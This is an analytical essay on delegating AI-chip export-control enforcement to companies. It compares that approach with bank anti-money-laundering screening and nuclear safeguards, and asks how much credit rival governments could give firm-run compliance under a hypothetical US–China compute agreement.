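| Nvidia's compliance posts | No specific duty to create them | Reports about Megaspeed | Officials and journalists | Over a year after Cotton's letter | In place by December 2026 |
| Microsoft | Its own terms of service | Employee protests | Journalists | Seven weeks from the report | Some services disabled |

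Outsiders found the problem in most of these cases, and the firms usually acted after someone questioned or accused them. Smaller prosecutions are similar. On 1 October 2026 officers arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business, over allegations that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false end-user papers. *5G CATS* (2026) notes that investigators built the case from shipping and payment records months or years after the sales. The US government says it has charged 17 people in six such investigations since President Trump returned to office.

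The delays support critics of delegation more than its defenders. But Nvidia's "no sell" decision, whatever happened afterwards, followed a confidential request for records, not a newspaper story. Regulators may get a faster response by asking large sellers about particular customers than by waiting for a scandal.

The cases cannot show how often firms refuse business when they should. A buyer that Nvidia turns away has no reason to announce it, and Nvidia may have promised to keep the customer's details confidential. Undetected diversions are also missing from the public record, which therefore consists mainly of failures that came to light. The record would look much the same whether sellers stopped half of all smugglers or only a few.

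The smuggling estimates set a loose limit on how much smuggling the firms could have prevented. If they had permanently blocked nine-tenths of the compute that smugglers sought, the total sought would have been 6.6 million H100 equivalents, or about 30% of the world's stock, which is hard to believe. The firms could still have refused nine in ten orders, because a buyer can take the same order to one reseller after another until one accepts it.

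BIS could learn more by requiring large sellers to report how many orders they put on hold, how many they later released, and who approved the release. It would learn little from a count of refusals alone, since a seller could raise that number by turning away small customers who had done nothing wrong. If prosecutors are right about Super Micro, it would have been useful for BIS to know the name of the executive who kept asking for the holds to end.

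## What banks' customer screening shows

Defenders and critics of delegation also disagree about whether firms that profit from their customers can learn to screen them reliably. There is too little evidence from the chip trade to settle this yet, because Nvidia's new compliance posts and the rule on remote access are only weeks old. Banks have screened their customers for decades, under the threat of very large penalties.

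A bank must find out who a customer is and, if the customer is a company, who owns it. It then monitors the customer's transactions for anything odd, such as a small shop depositing hundreds of thousands of dollars in cash. If the bank becomes suspicious, it reports the customer to a government financial intelligence unit, normally without telling the customer. If the customer is under sanctions, the bank must freeze the money or refuse the payment.

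### BNP Paribas

From 2004 to 2012 the French bank BNP Paribas knowingly moved more than $8.8 billion through the United States for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients under US sanctions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion* describes how the bank routed Sudanese payments through other banks to hide who was involved. When some Cuban payments were blocked in 2006, the bank deleted the Cuban names from the payment messages and resent the money as a lump sum.

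Prosecutors did not say what first alerted them to BNP Paribas, but the bank had many warnings. In August 2005, a senior compliance officer told colleagues that they were circumventing the embargo on Sudan, but the bank processed about $6.4 billion for Sudanese clients between July 2006 and June 2007. Its lawyers, American regulators and other banks also warned it. Its Iranian business continued into 2012, nearly two years after it started an internal investigation and promised to cooperate with the government. Compliance staff saw the problem but could not stop it, as in the allegations about Super Micro.

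The bank pleaded guilty in 2014 and paid $8.97 billion, slightly more than the full value of the transfers. This penalty was far harsher relative to profit than the fines in export law, because a bank keeps only a small fee from each transfer. If BNP Paribas earned 1%, or $88 million, the penalty was about 100 times its profit. In the earlier incentive model, a 1% chance of such a penalty would make the business unprofitable, compared with a 35% chance for a chip designer facing the maximum civil fine. BNP Paribas made the transfers anyway, perhaps because it thought its chance of punishment was even lower, or because it expected a much smaller penalty, since no global bank had pleaded guilty to sanctions violations on this scale before.

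New York's financial regulator extended the term of an outside monitor, in place since 2013, by two years. Thirteen employees, including the group's chief operating officer, had to leave the bank. The regulator also suspended dollar clearing (the processing of dollar payments) for one year in the business lines most involved. This partial ban was easier to carry out than a complete one, which would have disrupted many innocent customers. BIS could likewise impose a partial ban on a company such as Nvidia, which it would hesitate to ban from exporting altogether.

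The judge expected the forfeiture to deter other banks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Sentenced For Conspiring To Violate The International Emergency Economic Powers*. Manhattan's district attorney said that his office's seven large sanctions cases since 2009 had fundamentally changed how all banks did business.

### TD Bank

TD Bank's failures lasted from January 2014, six months before the BNP Paribas plea, to October 2023. They show that a large bank could neglect its screening for almost ten years while other banks were paying billions in penalties. Because the failures mostly concerned money laundering and not sanctions, they do not show that the BNP Paribas penalty had no effect.

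TD's main failure was not looking for suspicious activity. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024) reports that senior executives held the budget flat while profits grew. From January 2018 to April 2024, the bank did not automatically monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion. It told branches to stop filing internal reports on certain suspicious customers, and let more than $5 billion of transactions pass through accounts it had already decided to close.

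Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank. One network gave employees over $57,000 in gift cards to keep processing its cash. Five employees helped another network by issuing dozens of ATM cards, which the launderers used to withdraw money in Colombia. In July 2026, *Ex-TD Bank employees sentenced in money-laundering scheme* (Ni, 2026) reported prison sentences for two former mid-level employees.

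TD did not come forward voluntarily. Prosecutors again did not say what had started their investigation, but regulators had penalised the bank for weak controls as early as 2013, and regulators and internal auditors kept finding faults. This is a problem for defenders of delegation, who rely on the state to supervise the firms, because the supervisors noticed TD's failures and still did not get the bank to fix them.

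The Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, allows a fine of up to $500,000 for each day that a bank lacks a working programme. The Justice Department had never sought the maximum before, as Monaco, then deputy attorney general, noted in *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks Announcing TD Bank’s Guilty Plea*. From 1 January 2014 to 31 October 2023 there are 3,591 days, and TD received a 20% reduction for partial cooperation, so the fine should have been about

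3,591 × $500,000 × 0.8 ≈ $1.44 billion.

The actual fine was $1.43 billion, and TD forfeited another $452 million.

Banks incur this kind of fine for failing to check their customers, even without proof that they knew about a particular launderer, so they gain nothing by staying ignorant. Export law has no general equivalent for chip sellers, whose liability for a later diversion usually depends on what they knew.

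The daily fine, which comes to $182.5 million a year, may still be too low. TD spent $561 million repairing its US programme in 2026 and expects to spend $350 million to $400 million in 2027, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026). The American penalties totalled more than $3 billion, or a little over $300 million for each year of failure. TD saved less than $561 million a year by neglecting its controls, because repairs cost more than routine upkeep, but fines alone may not have made the neglect unprofitable.

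TD also had to accept an independent monitor for three years, stricter approval for new products and a $434 billion cap on the assets of its US banks, as Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024) reports. The more TD wants to grow, the more business the cap forces it to forgo. TD's executives say its customer screening and data are now much stronger, but they do not expect to finish their planned repairs until 2027, more than three years after the period the plea covers.

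### How much dirty money is stopped

Authorities recover very little of what criminals earn. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, or 2.7% of world output, and that authorities seized or froze around 0.2% of such money. Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated in 2016 that EU countries permanently confiscated about 1.1% of criminal proceeds.

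Nobody can observe the total amount laundered, so the UN office had to combine earlier estimates of uneven quality. If the true total were half the estimate, the recovery rate would still be only 0.4%. It would reach 10% only if the total were $32 billion, which is hard to believe. The conclusion that authorities recover little is therefore much more secure than either percentage.

Recovery is a poor measure of screening, however, because police and courts confiscate money, while banks mostly report or refuse it. When a bank turns away a launderer, the recovery rate is the same whether the launderer gives up or goes to another bank, in which case the refusal achieved little. The public record of chip smuggling has a similar gap, since it includes few of the sales that firms refused.

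Even a careful bank has to find a few bad transactions among a very large number of good ones. At TD, the three networks moved $670 million, about one dollar for every $27,000 that went unmonitored, though there may have been other launderers and the periods do not match exactly. Chip sellers are looking for a much larger share, which is much easier to find. By Epoch AI's median estimate, about 3% of the world's AI compute had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

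### Customers that banks drop

A bank can also refuse too many customers. Suppose a money-transfer shop earns a bank $2,000 a year in profit but has a one in a thousand chance each year of involving it in a laundering case that costs $5 million. The expected loss is $5,000 a year, so the bank does better to close the account, even though 999 in 1,000 such shops would cause no trouble that year. A thorough check would not make the account worth keeping if it cost $3,000, which is more than the year's profit. Banks sometimes respond by dropping whole trades, charities or countries, which is known as de-risking.

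The GAO estimated in 2018 that about 80% of banks along the US border with Mexico had closed accounts between 2014 and 2016 for reasons related to money-laundering risk. The Bank for International Settlements found that the number of active correspondent banks, which handle payments for banks in other countries, fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018. Neither figure shows how many honest customers lost access. Some closed accounts were suspicious, and some correspondent banks left because of mergers or low profits.

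Complaints from Malaysia since November 2026 sound similar. Richard Rudometkin, the server-company executive who objected to a new layer of compliance for vetted customers, also told Martin that the American rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that investors and lenders are now reassessing the risks, and that projects dependent on Chinese demand are especially exposed. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports calls for clearer guidance. According to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026), the Malaysian government planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects once Washington had officially explained its requirements.

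The cause is different, though, because BIS named Malaysia as a country with a high risk of diversion, whereas de-risking is a bank's own decision. Rudometkin was trying to get his customers approved, not dropping them. Chip sellers have more reason than banks to help customers get approved because their orders are larger. At $50,000 a chip, an order for 300 chips is worth $15 million, and a reseller with a 10% margin would earn $1.5 million, enough to pay for a thorough check. A university that wants eight chips is more likely to be turned away. The lenders' reaction is closer to de-risking, since they may avoid a sound project merely because it is in Malaysia.

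### How governments grade one another

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Experts from several governments visit a country and give it forty grades for its laws and institutions and eleven for results. Both sets use four-point scales, and the top two grades on each count as satisfactory.

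One of the eleven results is whether banks and other private firms apply suitable checks and report suspicious transactions. A country cannot get a good grade for this just by passing a law that requires them to. So private firms' performance already counts towards a state's standing in one working system, but only after outsiders have assessed that performance.

In its *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards*, FATF (2022) compared the grades of 120 countries and territories.

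| What FATF graded | Satisfactory laws | Satisfactory results |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all grades | 76% | 21% |
| Average for FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Average for other countries | 73% | 14% |
| Transparency about who owns companies | 52% | 9% |
| Prevention by private firms | 81% (for customer identification) | About 3% |

The averages imply that at least about 55 countries in 100 have good laws but poor results. That minimum (76 minus 21) assumes that every country with good results also has good laws. The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because FATF updated the legal grades as countries improved their laws but kept the results grades from the original evaluations, some of them several years old.

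No FATF member got a satisfactory grade for prevention by private firms, although the members include some of the world's largest financial centres. But this grade also covers lawyers, estate agents and accountants, who do much worse than banks. In a sample of 59 countries, banks reported suspicious transactions in line with the risks in 72% of countries, while lawyers and notaries did so in 6%. Banks have had more supervision than these professions, so their better performance is some evidence that profit-seeking firms can improve under supervision. FATF also found that large multinational institutions understood their risks better than small ones, which is a reason to expect more from Nvidia than from a small reseller.

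The grading seems to have changed laws more than behaviour. The share of countries with satisfactory laws rose from 36% in 2012 to 76%. But nearly two-thirds of sampled countries finished their assessment of laundering risks in the year before their inspection, which suggests that some were preparing for it. Wealth Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes for financial compliance* reports that FATF more recently found major or structural deficiencies in prosecuting terrorist financing in nearly 70% of the jurisdictions it had assessed, though these are mainly failures by governments rather than banks.

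A country faces a further review if it fails 20 or more of the 40 legal standards, or three of the six most important ones. It also faces review if at least nine of the eleven outcomes are unsatisfactory, including two with the lowest grade, or if six outcomes have the lowest grade. A country can therefore do badly on eight outcomes, including prevention by private firms, and still avoid a review based on outcomes.

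FATF may then put the country on its public "grey list" and monitor it until it completes an action plan. In June 2026 FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina and removed Algeria and Namibia (ANI, *FATF Updates High-Risk Jurisdictions List*, 2026). In October it removed four more countries but kept Vietnam on the list and warned it about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, 2026). By 2022 FATF had publicly identified more than 80 jurisdictions, and over 60 of them had made the required changes.

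A separate list covers the most serious cases. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea and to require extra checks on business with Myanmar. The US Treasury's financial crimes unit tells American banks to take FATF's position into account, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). Banks in other countries thus help impose the penalty. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of a country's annual output. Part of that fall may be de-risking, which harms honest businesses because of their government's poor grades.

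### Where chips differ from money

There are thousands of banks but only a few important chip designers, so a regulator can watch Nvidia more closely than it could watch every bank. But excessive caution by a chip designer could do more harm than the same caution by a single bank, because a customer dropped by one bank can often find another, while a country that Nvidia stopped supplying would have trouble replacing it.

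Chips are also physical, so an inspector can still look for a missing one a year after the sale, whereas launderers can move money through several accounts in a day. Mistakes also last longer, since a smuggled chip may keep working for years. Cloud computing is closer to banking, because a provider can suspend a customer's service much as a bank freezes an account.

Banks have to report their suspicions to a financial intelligence unit, which can combine reports from many banks. An international network linked 165 of these units in 2020. A chip seller that cannot resolve a red flag may simply drop the sale. BIS may then never hear of the buyer, and the next reseller has to screen the buyer without knowing what the first seller found.

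Governments also broadly agree on reducing money laundering, whereas China has no reason to help the United States keep chips from Chinese companies. The BNP Paribas case is a closer parallel in this respect, because a French bank had to apply American sanctions to keep its access to dollars. A data centre operator in Malaysia may similarly have to apply American rules to keep buying American chips.

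No body like FATF inspects how countries control compute, and one that worked at FATF's pace would be too slow. FATF's fourth round of evaluations began in 2013 and had covered only 120 of 205 jurisdictions by the end of 2021. Nvidia released several generations of chips in that time. Many governments also lack the records that inspectors would need. In December 2026 Malaysia asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said the authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules because they had no proper records of who the customers were (CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026)).

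## How much credit another government should give

A government trying to judge how well another country controls its compute has no equivalent of FATF grades to consult. It has only the text of the rules, a few prosecutions and whatever the companies publish. The lack of grades would matter most under an agreement between rivals. No such agreement exists, but suppose the United States and China each promised to stop anyone from training an AI model above a certain size, and each left the checking to its own cloud providers. Beijing would have to decide how far to rely on Microsoft and Amazon, and Washington how far to rely on Alibaba and Tencent.

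### Two kinds of promise

A government that delegates enforcement could be promising only to pass a law, check that providers follow it and punish those that don't. Or it could be promising that nobody on its territory will train a model above the agreed size. International lawyers make a similar distinction between obligations of conduct and obligations of result.

Delegated compliance is good evidence that a state is making its firms try to meet its commitments. A rival government can read the law, count the penalties and see which sales companies give up. Much of this would be hard to fake. A government that only wanted to look strict would be unlikely to collect a $252 million penalty from Applied Materials, one of its own leading makers of chip equipment.

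The same compliance is weak evidence that the limit holds, because efforts to enforce a limit do not show how much got past it. The Super Micro indictment shows that American prosecutors pursue alleged smugglers even when one of them co-founded a large American company. If the allegations are true, it also shows that at least $510 million worth of servers reached China. The indictment should reassure a government that asked the United States only to try to enforce the limit, but it should alarm one that was relying on the limit to hold.

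Whether a rival government needs a promise of results or only of sincere effort depends on how much a breach would harm it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, because restraining themselves alone could put them at a strategic disadvantage. A state with that worry needs the limit to hold, because a sincere effort that failed could still leave it behind.

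### What a clean report is worth

Suppose Beijing initially puts the chance of a serious breach on American compute in a given year at 20%. Suppose also that American providers detect 60% of these breaches and report half of those they detect, perhaps because the other half involve valuable customers. They never report a breach that did not happen, and this year they report nothing.

Out of 100 such years, 20 would include a breach. The providers would detect 12 of these breaches and report 6, so 14 years with a breach would still end in a clean report, as would all 80 years without one. The chance of a breach after a clean report is therefore

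14 ÷ (14 + 80) ≈ 15%.

The screening has lowered Beijing's estimate by only five percentage points. If the providers reported everything they detected, only 8 breaches would go unreported, and the estimate would fall to 8 ÷ 88, or about 9%. Better detection alone would help less. If they detected every breach but still reported only half, 10 would go unreported, and the estimate would fall to 10 ÷ 90, or about 11%.

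If the providers' reporting stays half-hearted but an independent inspector catches half of all breaches, whatever the providers do, the inspector misses 7 of the 14 unreported breaches. The chance of a breach after a clean result from both is then 7 ÷ 87, or about 8%. Adding the inspector gives Beijing slightly more assurance than complete honesty from the providers would, even though the inspector is worse than the providers at finding breaches.

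The difference between a 15% and an 8% chance of an American breach could decide whether the agreement survives. Suppose Beijing gains 1 from restraint if the Americans also comply and loses 9 if they cheat. Beijing should then keep to the agreement only while the chance of a breach is below 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. The providers' word alone leaves the chance at 15%, which is too high, but the inspector's confirmation lowers it to 8%.

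A long run of clean reports may not help much either. Suppose any breach lasts four years. If providers decided afresh each year whether to report it, four clean reports would lower the chance of a breach to about 6%. But a company that hid a breach last year will probably hide it again. If there is a 50% chance that the provider concerned would never report it, four clean reports would lower the chance of a breach only to about 11%, and further clean reports would hardly change it.

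### When the inspector and the firm miss the same things

The 8% figure assumes that the inspector's mistakes are independent of the providers'. Suppose instead that the breaches providers cannot detect all involve well-forged customer records, and that the inspector works from the same records. The inspector then catches half of the breaches that providers could have detected, and none of the others.

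Of the 20 breaches, 8 involve forged records that nobody detects. Providers detect the other 12 but report only 6, and the inspector finds 3 of the remaining 6. That leaves 11 breaches that are neither reported nor found by the inspector, so the chance of a breach after a clean result is 11 ÷ 91, or about 12%, which is again above Beijing's limit. More inspectors of the same kind could not lower the chance below 8 ÷ 88, or about 9%, because none of them would catch the forgeries.

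Avellar and Grunewald note that inspectors can confirm that the right chips are present only if they have a record of which chips should be there. That record often comes from the exporter or the chips' owner. In the Super Micro case, the conspirators allegedly prepared some of the same dummy servers for the company's audit and for the Commerce Department's inspection four months later. A foreign government that heard both checks had passed might have counted them as two pieces of evidence, although the same deception could have produced both results.

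Adding a check that fails for different reasons is better than repeating one that has already passed. For example, a power meter is a useful addition to billing records because someone who can forge an invoice may not be able to hide the electricity that 10,000 chips use.

### How nuclear inspectors check a state's accounts

Nuclear safeguards also begin with the people who run the plants. In most countries without nuclear weapons, the operator of a plant keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium, and the national authorities report them to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's inspectors then take their own measurements. They compare what the plant should hold with what it does hold:

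missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The accounting method used for nuclear material also works for chips. A data centre that starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000 and sends away 500 should have 11,500. If inspectors count 11,300, 200 are missing. Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because inspectors can count them exactly. A plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1% could be wrong by 80 kg, ten times the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a possible bomb.

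But counting chips gives less assurance than weighing plutonium, because a chip can train a forbidden model without leaving its rack, whereas plutonium has to leave storage to be used in a weapon. So an inspector who finds all 11,500 chips still has to find out what they have been used for.

| Step | Nuclear material | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| The operator keeps accounts | Plants record their stocks and transfers | Providers keep billing records and logs of which chips each customer used |
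| The state reports them | National authorities report to the IAEA | BIS receives licence applications and some reports, but no international body receives accounts |
| Outsiders measure independently | IAEA inspectors take measurements and install cameras | No international body does this |
| States act on violations | The IAEA mainly refers cases to governments through the UN Security Council | Each government punishes firms under its own law |

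The most serious gap is the lack of independent measurement. Accredited auditors would not fill it for a rival government, even if BIS set up the accreditation system that Avellar and Grunewald say does not yet exist. A BIS-approved auditor might be independent of Nvidia, but Beijing would still see it as an American appointee. Baker and colleagues plan for the harder case, in which chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users all help their government cheat. Separating the seller from its auditor provides little protection against that kind of collusion.

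### Checking an agreement on AI

Baker and colleagues adapted their scheme from one that the IAEA uses. Organisations that own or use large amounts of compute would declare their clusters and what they did with them. A verifier outside the organisation would then check that:

- the organisation really did the work it declared;
- that work followed the rules;
- the declared clusters did no other large jobs;
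- there are no large hidden clusters.

A cheater will target the weakest check. If the verifier would catch 90% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden clusters, a careful cheater builds a hidden cluster, and the useful figure is 20%. In the earlier example, a clean result would then lower the chance of a breach only from 20% to about 17%. Iraq did something similar before 1991, concealing much of its nuclear weapons programme while IAEA inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Many governments later gave the agency wider access.

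Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to verify compliance. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. The researchers expect that a cheater could get around the technical methods until much more research has been done, whereas governments could start using the others with little preparation. They found only small amounts of funding for the hardware research, including $4.1 million for one approach in 2024.

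Whistleblowers are promising because large AI projects need many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not including Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.99²⁸⁷ ≈ 94%.

If ten carefully chosen people know about the cheating, the chance that at least one of them reveals it is about 10%. A government that wanted to cheat would keep the group small, and automated AI research will make that easier. It could also threaten anyone who talked, which matters more in some countries than in others.

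Even the complete scheme would miss some of what current American rules prohibit. It covers work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, while the November 2026 rule requires a licence for anything above about 300 Blackwell chips. A pledge between rivals would probably need a much higher threshold than a unilateral control, because each side would have to convince the other.

The United States and China would also have to choose a verifier. They could use a third party like the IAEA, or check each other's compliance themselves, as Washington and Moscow did under their bilateral arms agreements. Baker and colleagues think states may trust a third party more, although it would take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major power.

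### The Chinese objection to tracking

A check that reassures one government can alarm another. On 31 July 2025, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chips. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator claimed unnamed American AI experts had said Nvidia could already track its chips and disable them remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors allowing remote access or control. The regulator invoked Chinese laws on network security, data security and personal information, according to China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

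The summons came about two weeks after the Trump administration had allowed H20 sales to resume, so Beijing may have had commercial motives as well. It had also noticed that American lawmakers wanted to require tracking in exported chips through the Chip Security Act, introduced that May. One of the bill's sponsors spoke of keeping powerful AI out of the wrong hands, which a Chinese buyer could easily hear as a plan to use the buyer's own data centre against it.

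Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool answers only part of this objection. It can't switch a chip off, but it still reports on a customer's machines to an American company. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides examine any monitoring device before installing it, and that several parties approve any action that would disable a chip. They also describe ways to send the verifier only a short result, such as pass or fail, instead of the underlying data. These are reasonable answers, but an American company cannot put these measures in place alone.

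The Chinese government has a broader objection to the November 2026 rule. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry accused the United States of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and foreign ones, and of departing from an understanding between the two presidents. It threatened countermeasures, Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports.

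China is the target of this rule, so it has no reason to give the United States credit for enforcing it. But the dispute could make a later agreement harder. If a Malaysian data centre turns away a Chinese customer to comply with the rule, Beijing sees a company taking part in a foreign blockade, yet it might one day have to rely on the same chipmakers and cloud providers to vouch for an American promise. China's countermeasures could also make screening less reliable. Since 2021 its commerce ministry has had the power to forbid companies to comply with foreign laws that it considers unjustified. If it used that power against ownership checks, sellers would have to accept incomplete ownership information or give up the sale.

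### Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia's government has cooperated with the new rule but has not made it a promise of its own. Two days after BIS announced the rule, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Malaysian data centres should comply with it (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). On 23 November the US Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. Malaysia then told the operators of its 117 approved data centre projects not to host these companies, lease them capacity or do other business with them (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026).

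An operator can easily apply a list of seven names, but the owners can easily evade it by registering an eighth company. This is partly why Johari wants the names of all importers of advanced Nvidia chips, so that Malaysian regulators could track the shipments themselves.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept American conditions on chips that American companies make there, but would not agree to terms that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing and producing for their own markets. He said that if China imposed similar conditions on its companies, that would be a matter for the companies, not the government (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). Anwar was talking about chips made in Malaysia, so he did not directly reject the limits on rented compute. But he treated foreign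 conditions as something companies accept, which suggests that Malaysia would not regard the companies' compliance as a Malaysian pledge.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, took a similar position more bluntly on 24 November, telling journalists, "We do not enforce America's export controls." He added that Singapore did not want companies to use it to evade those controls. The journalist Wong (2026), in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, reports that the two governments are working on a way to share information and let the United States do its own enforcement. Singapore is also investigating whether Megaspeed broke Singaporean law. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said Singapore wants legitimate businesses to keep "trusted access" to AI infrastructure (Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’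 for legitimate businesses*).

Singapore is therefore offering only to make an effort within its own laws. It could not honestly promise that no restricted chip will pass through the country, and the narrower commitment is easier to keep. Lawrence Wong said his government did not have full information on where the chips ended up, and that the United States had supplied only some of what Singapore asked for.

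### The threat against countries that tolerate evasion

The United States has nevertheless warned governments that it may hold them responsible. BIS wrote in the November rule that the Commerce Department would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". Such a country could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the American export system. Companies and individuals involved in the evasion could also be added to the Entity List or temporarily lose access to American exports.

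On a fair reading, this requires a government to try to stop evasion. A government that investigates smugglers but fails to catch some of them is not tolerating evasion. The United States has itself failed to stop much smuggling, so it would be inconsistent to expect a perfect result from Malaysia. But the Commerce Department will judge whether a government is trying, and a government without import records will find that hard to prove.

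The threat may also discourage governments from looking for chip smuggling. A country that uncovers a smuggling network on its territory and announces it gives Washington evidence of evasion there, so it might prefer not to know, just as a chip seller might. Baker and colleagues suggest a useful rule for assigning blame under an international agreement. A cloud provider or host government can reasonably be expected to discover a violation before an outside verifier does, so it would have a duty to report one. Suspicion would then fall on the party it reported, and would extend to the provider or government itself only if it stayed silent. BIS could follow this approach by promising that a country's own reports will not count against it.

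Better information would make the threat fairer too. Companies with American headquarters will have to file monthly reports to use their exemption from the new licences, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Those reports and other companies' licence applications should soon give BIS many of the names that Johari has asked for. Some of this information is commercially sensitive, but governments share sensitive customs records in other investigations.

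### Chinese firms as enforcers

Washington would face much the same problem with a Chinese pledge. If China promised to limit the training of very large models, Alibaba and Tencent would be among the providers checking their customers, and Huawei would know where many of the chips had gone. The US government regards Alibaba and Tencent as military companies, so it would be unlikely to accept a clean report from either as proof that China was keeping its promise.

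An exchange in October 2026 suggests how another government might receive such a report. The US government had ordered its civilian agencies to stop using AI products from Chinese companies. *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (China Economic Net, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry objected and said these companies had consistently been committed to providing safe and reliable services. That statement contained nothing American officials could check, and an American statement that Nvidia takes compliance seriously has the same problem for Chinese officials.

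The Chinese government can probably make a cloud provider follow an order quickly, so other governments have reason to believe a promise that its firms will try to enforce a commitment. But it can also make the provider keep quiet about a breach, which makes reports of compliance less credible. American companies are freer to contradict their government, although a chipmaker that needs export licences and the president's goodwill is not completely free.

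Technical evidence from the chips would face the same distrust. Baker and colleagues list Huawei, along with Nvidia and Google, among the designers that have built or announced versions of confidential computing, so a Huawei chip might one day produce a signed record of its work. But Beijing suspects that Nvidia's chips contain hidden functions, and Washington would suspect the same of Huawei's. Monitoring devices outside the chips would avoid some of this problem if both sides had inspected them.

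Smuggled chips would also complicate a full Chinese declaration. Epoch AI estimates that they made up roughly a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025. If China listed them, the list would help American prosecutors identify the buyers and trace the smugglers. If China left them out, the verifier would start with about a third of the compute missing. An agreement would probably need to bar using the declarations to punish past purchases, a condition that American supporters of export controls would dislike.

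The United States already relies on Chinese companies in one case. Chinese cloud providers that buy H200s under licence have to screen their own customers. Officials accept this partly because H200s are not the best American chips and because BIS can refuse the next licence. A government can reasonably trust a rival's firms a little when the loss would be modest and it can quickly stop cooperating.

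### How quickly a unilateral control can disappear

Careful screening by firms cannot preserve a limit that the government abandons. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, four months after publishing it and days before most companies would have had to comply. It did not remove most of the rule from the regulations until November 2026.

For 18 months, a foreign official who read the regulations would have found a worldwide licensing system that BIS had said it would not apply. The limit failed without anyone having to break the law, because a new president had a different policy. The United States had adopted the rule alone, so no other government had a right to object.

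The effect on a long promise can be large. Suppose that there is a 25% chance each year that the government drops a control. The chance that the control is still in force after three years is

0.75³ ≈ 42%.

A rival planning three years ahead should care more about that than about whether the chance of a breach this year is 8% or 15%.

A treaty can require a state to give notice before it leaves, but it would not remove the risk, because states leave treaties too. Before leaving its treaty with Russia on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 2019, the United States gave six months' notice, as the treaty required. Such notice gives other states time to adjust their plans. A law passed by Congress is also harder to drop than an agency's rule, although officials can still decline to enforce it.

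### Tests for giving credit

A rival government could ask five questions about a pledge that firms carry out. The November 2026 rule is a fair guide to how well an American pledge of this kind might work, although it was not a promise to any rival.

**Does the law require the firms to act?** The November rule requires data centre operators to have licences, and those that ignore it risk losing access to later chips. Nvidia's reported request that its partners keep Chinese business below half would fail this test, because Nvidia could withdraw it at will.

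**Can the other government see the evidence?** It needs more than a summary from the firms, though it need not see customers' names or code. Malaysia and Singapore have both complained that they lack information about the chips, even though they are on good terms with the United States, so a rival could expect even less. An agreement could help by treating refusal to cooperate with the verifier as a violation in itself, as Baker and colleagues suggest.

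Another government should give a check more credit if the person doing it is independent of both the firm and the firm's own government. Independence from the firm may be enough for the American public, which can vote out a government that misleads it. A rival government can't do that, so it has reason to require independence from the US government too. No current arrangement for compute would meet that requirement.

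**What happened after earlier failures?** The Commerce Department moved to blacklist Megaspeed about two years after it began investigating the company, but only two weeks after the scandal broke. The United States deserves some credit for eventually acting, and for doing so publicly, but a rival would have more confidence in a government that acted before the scandal was in the news.

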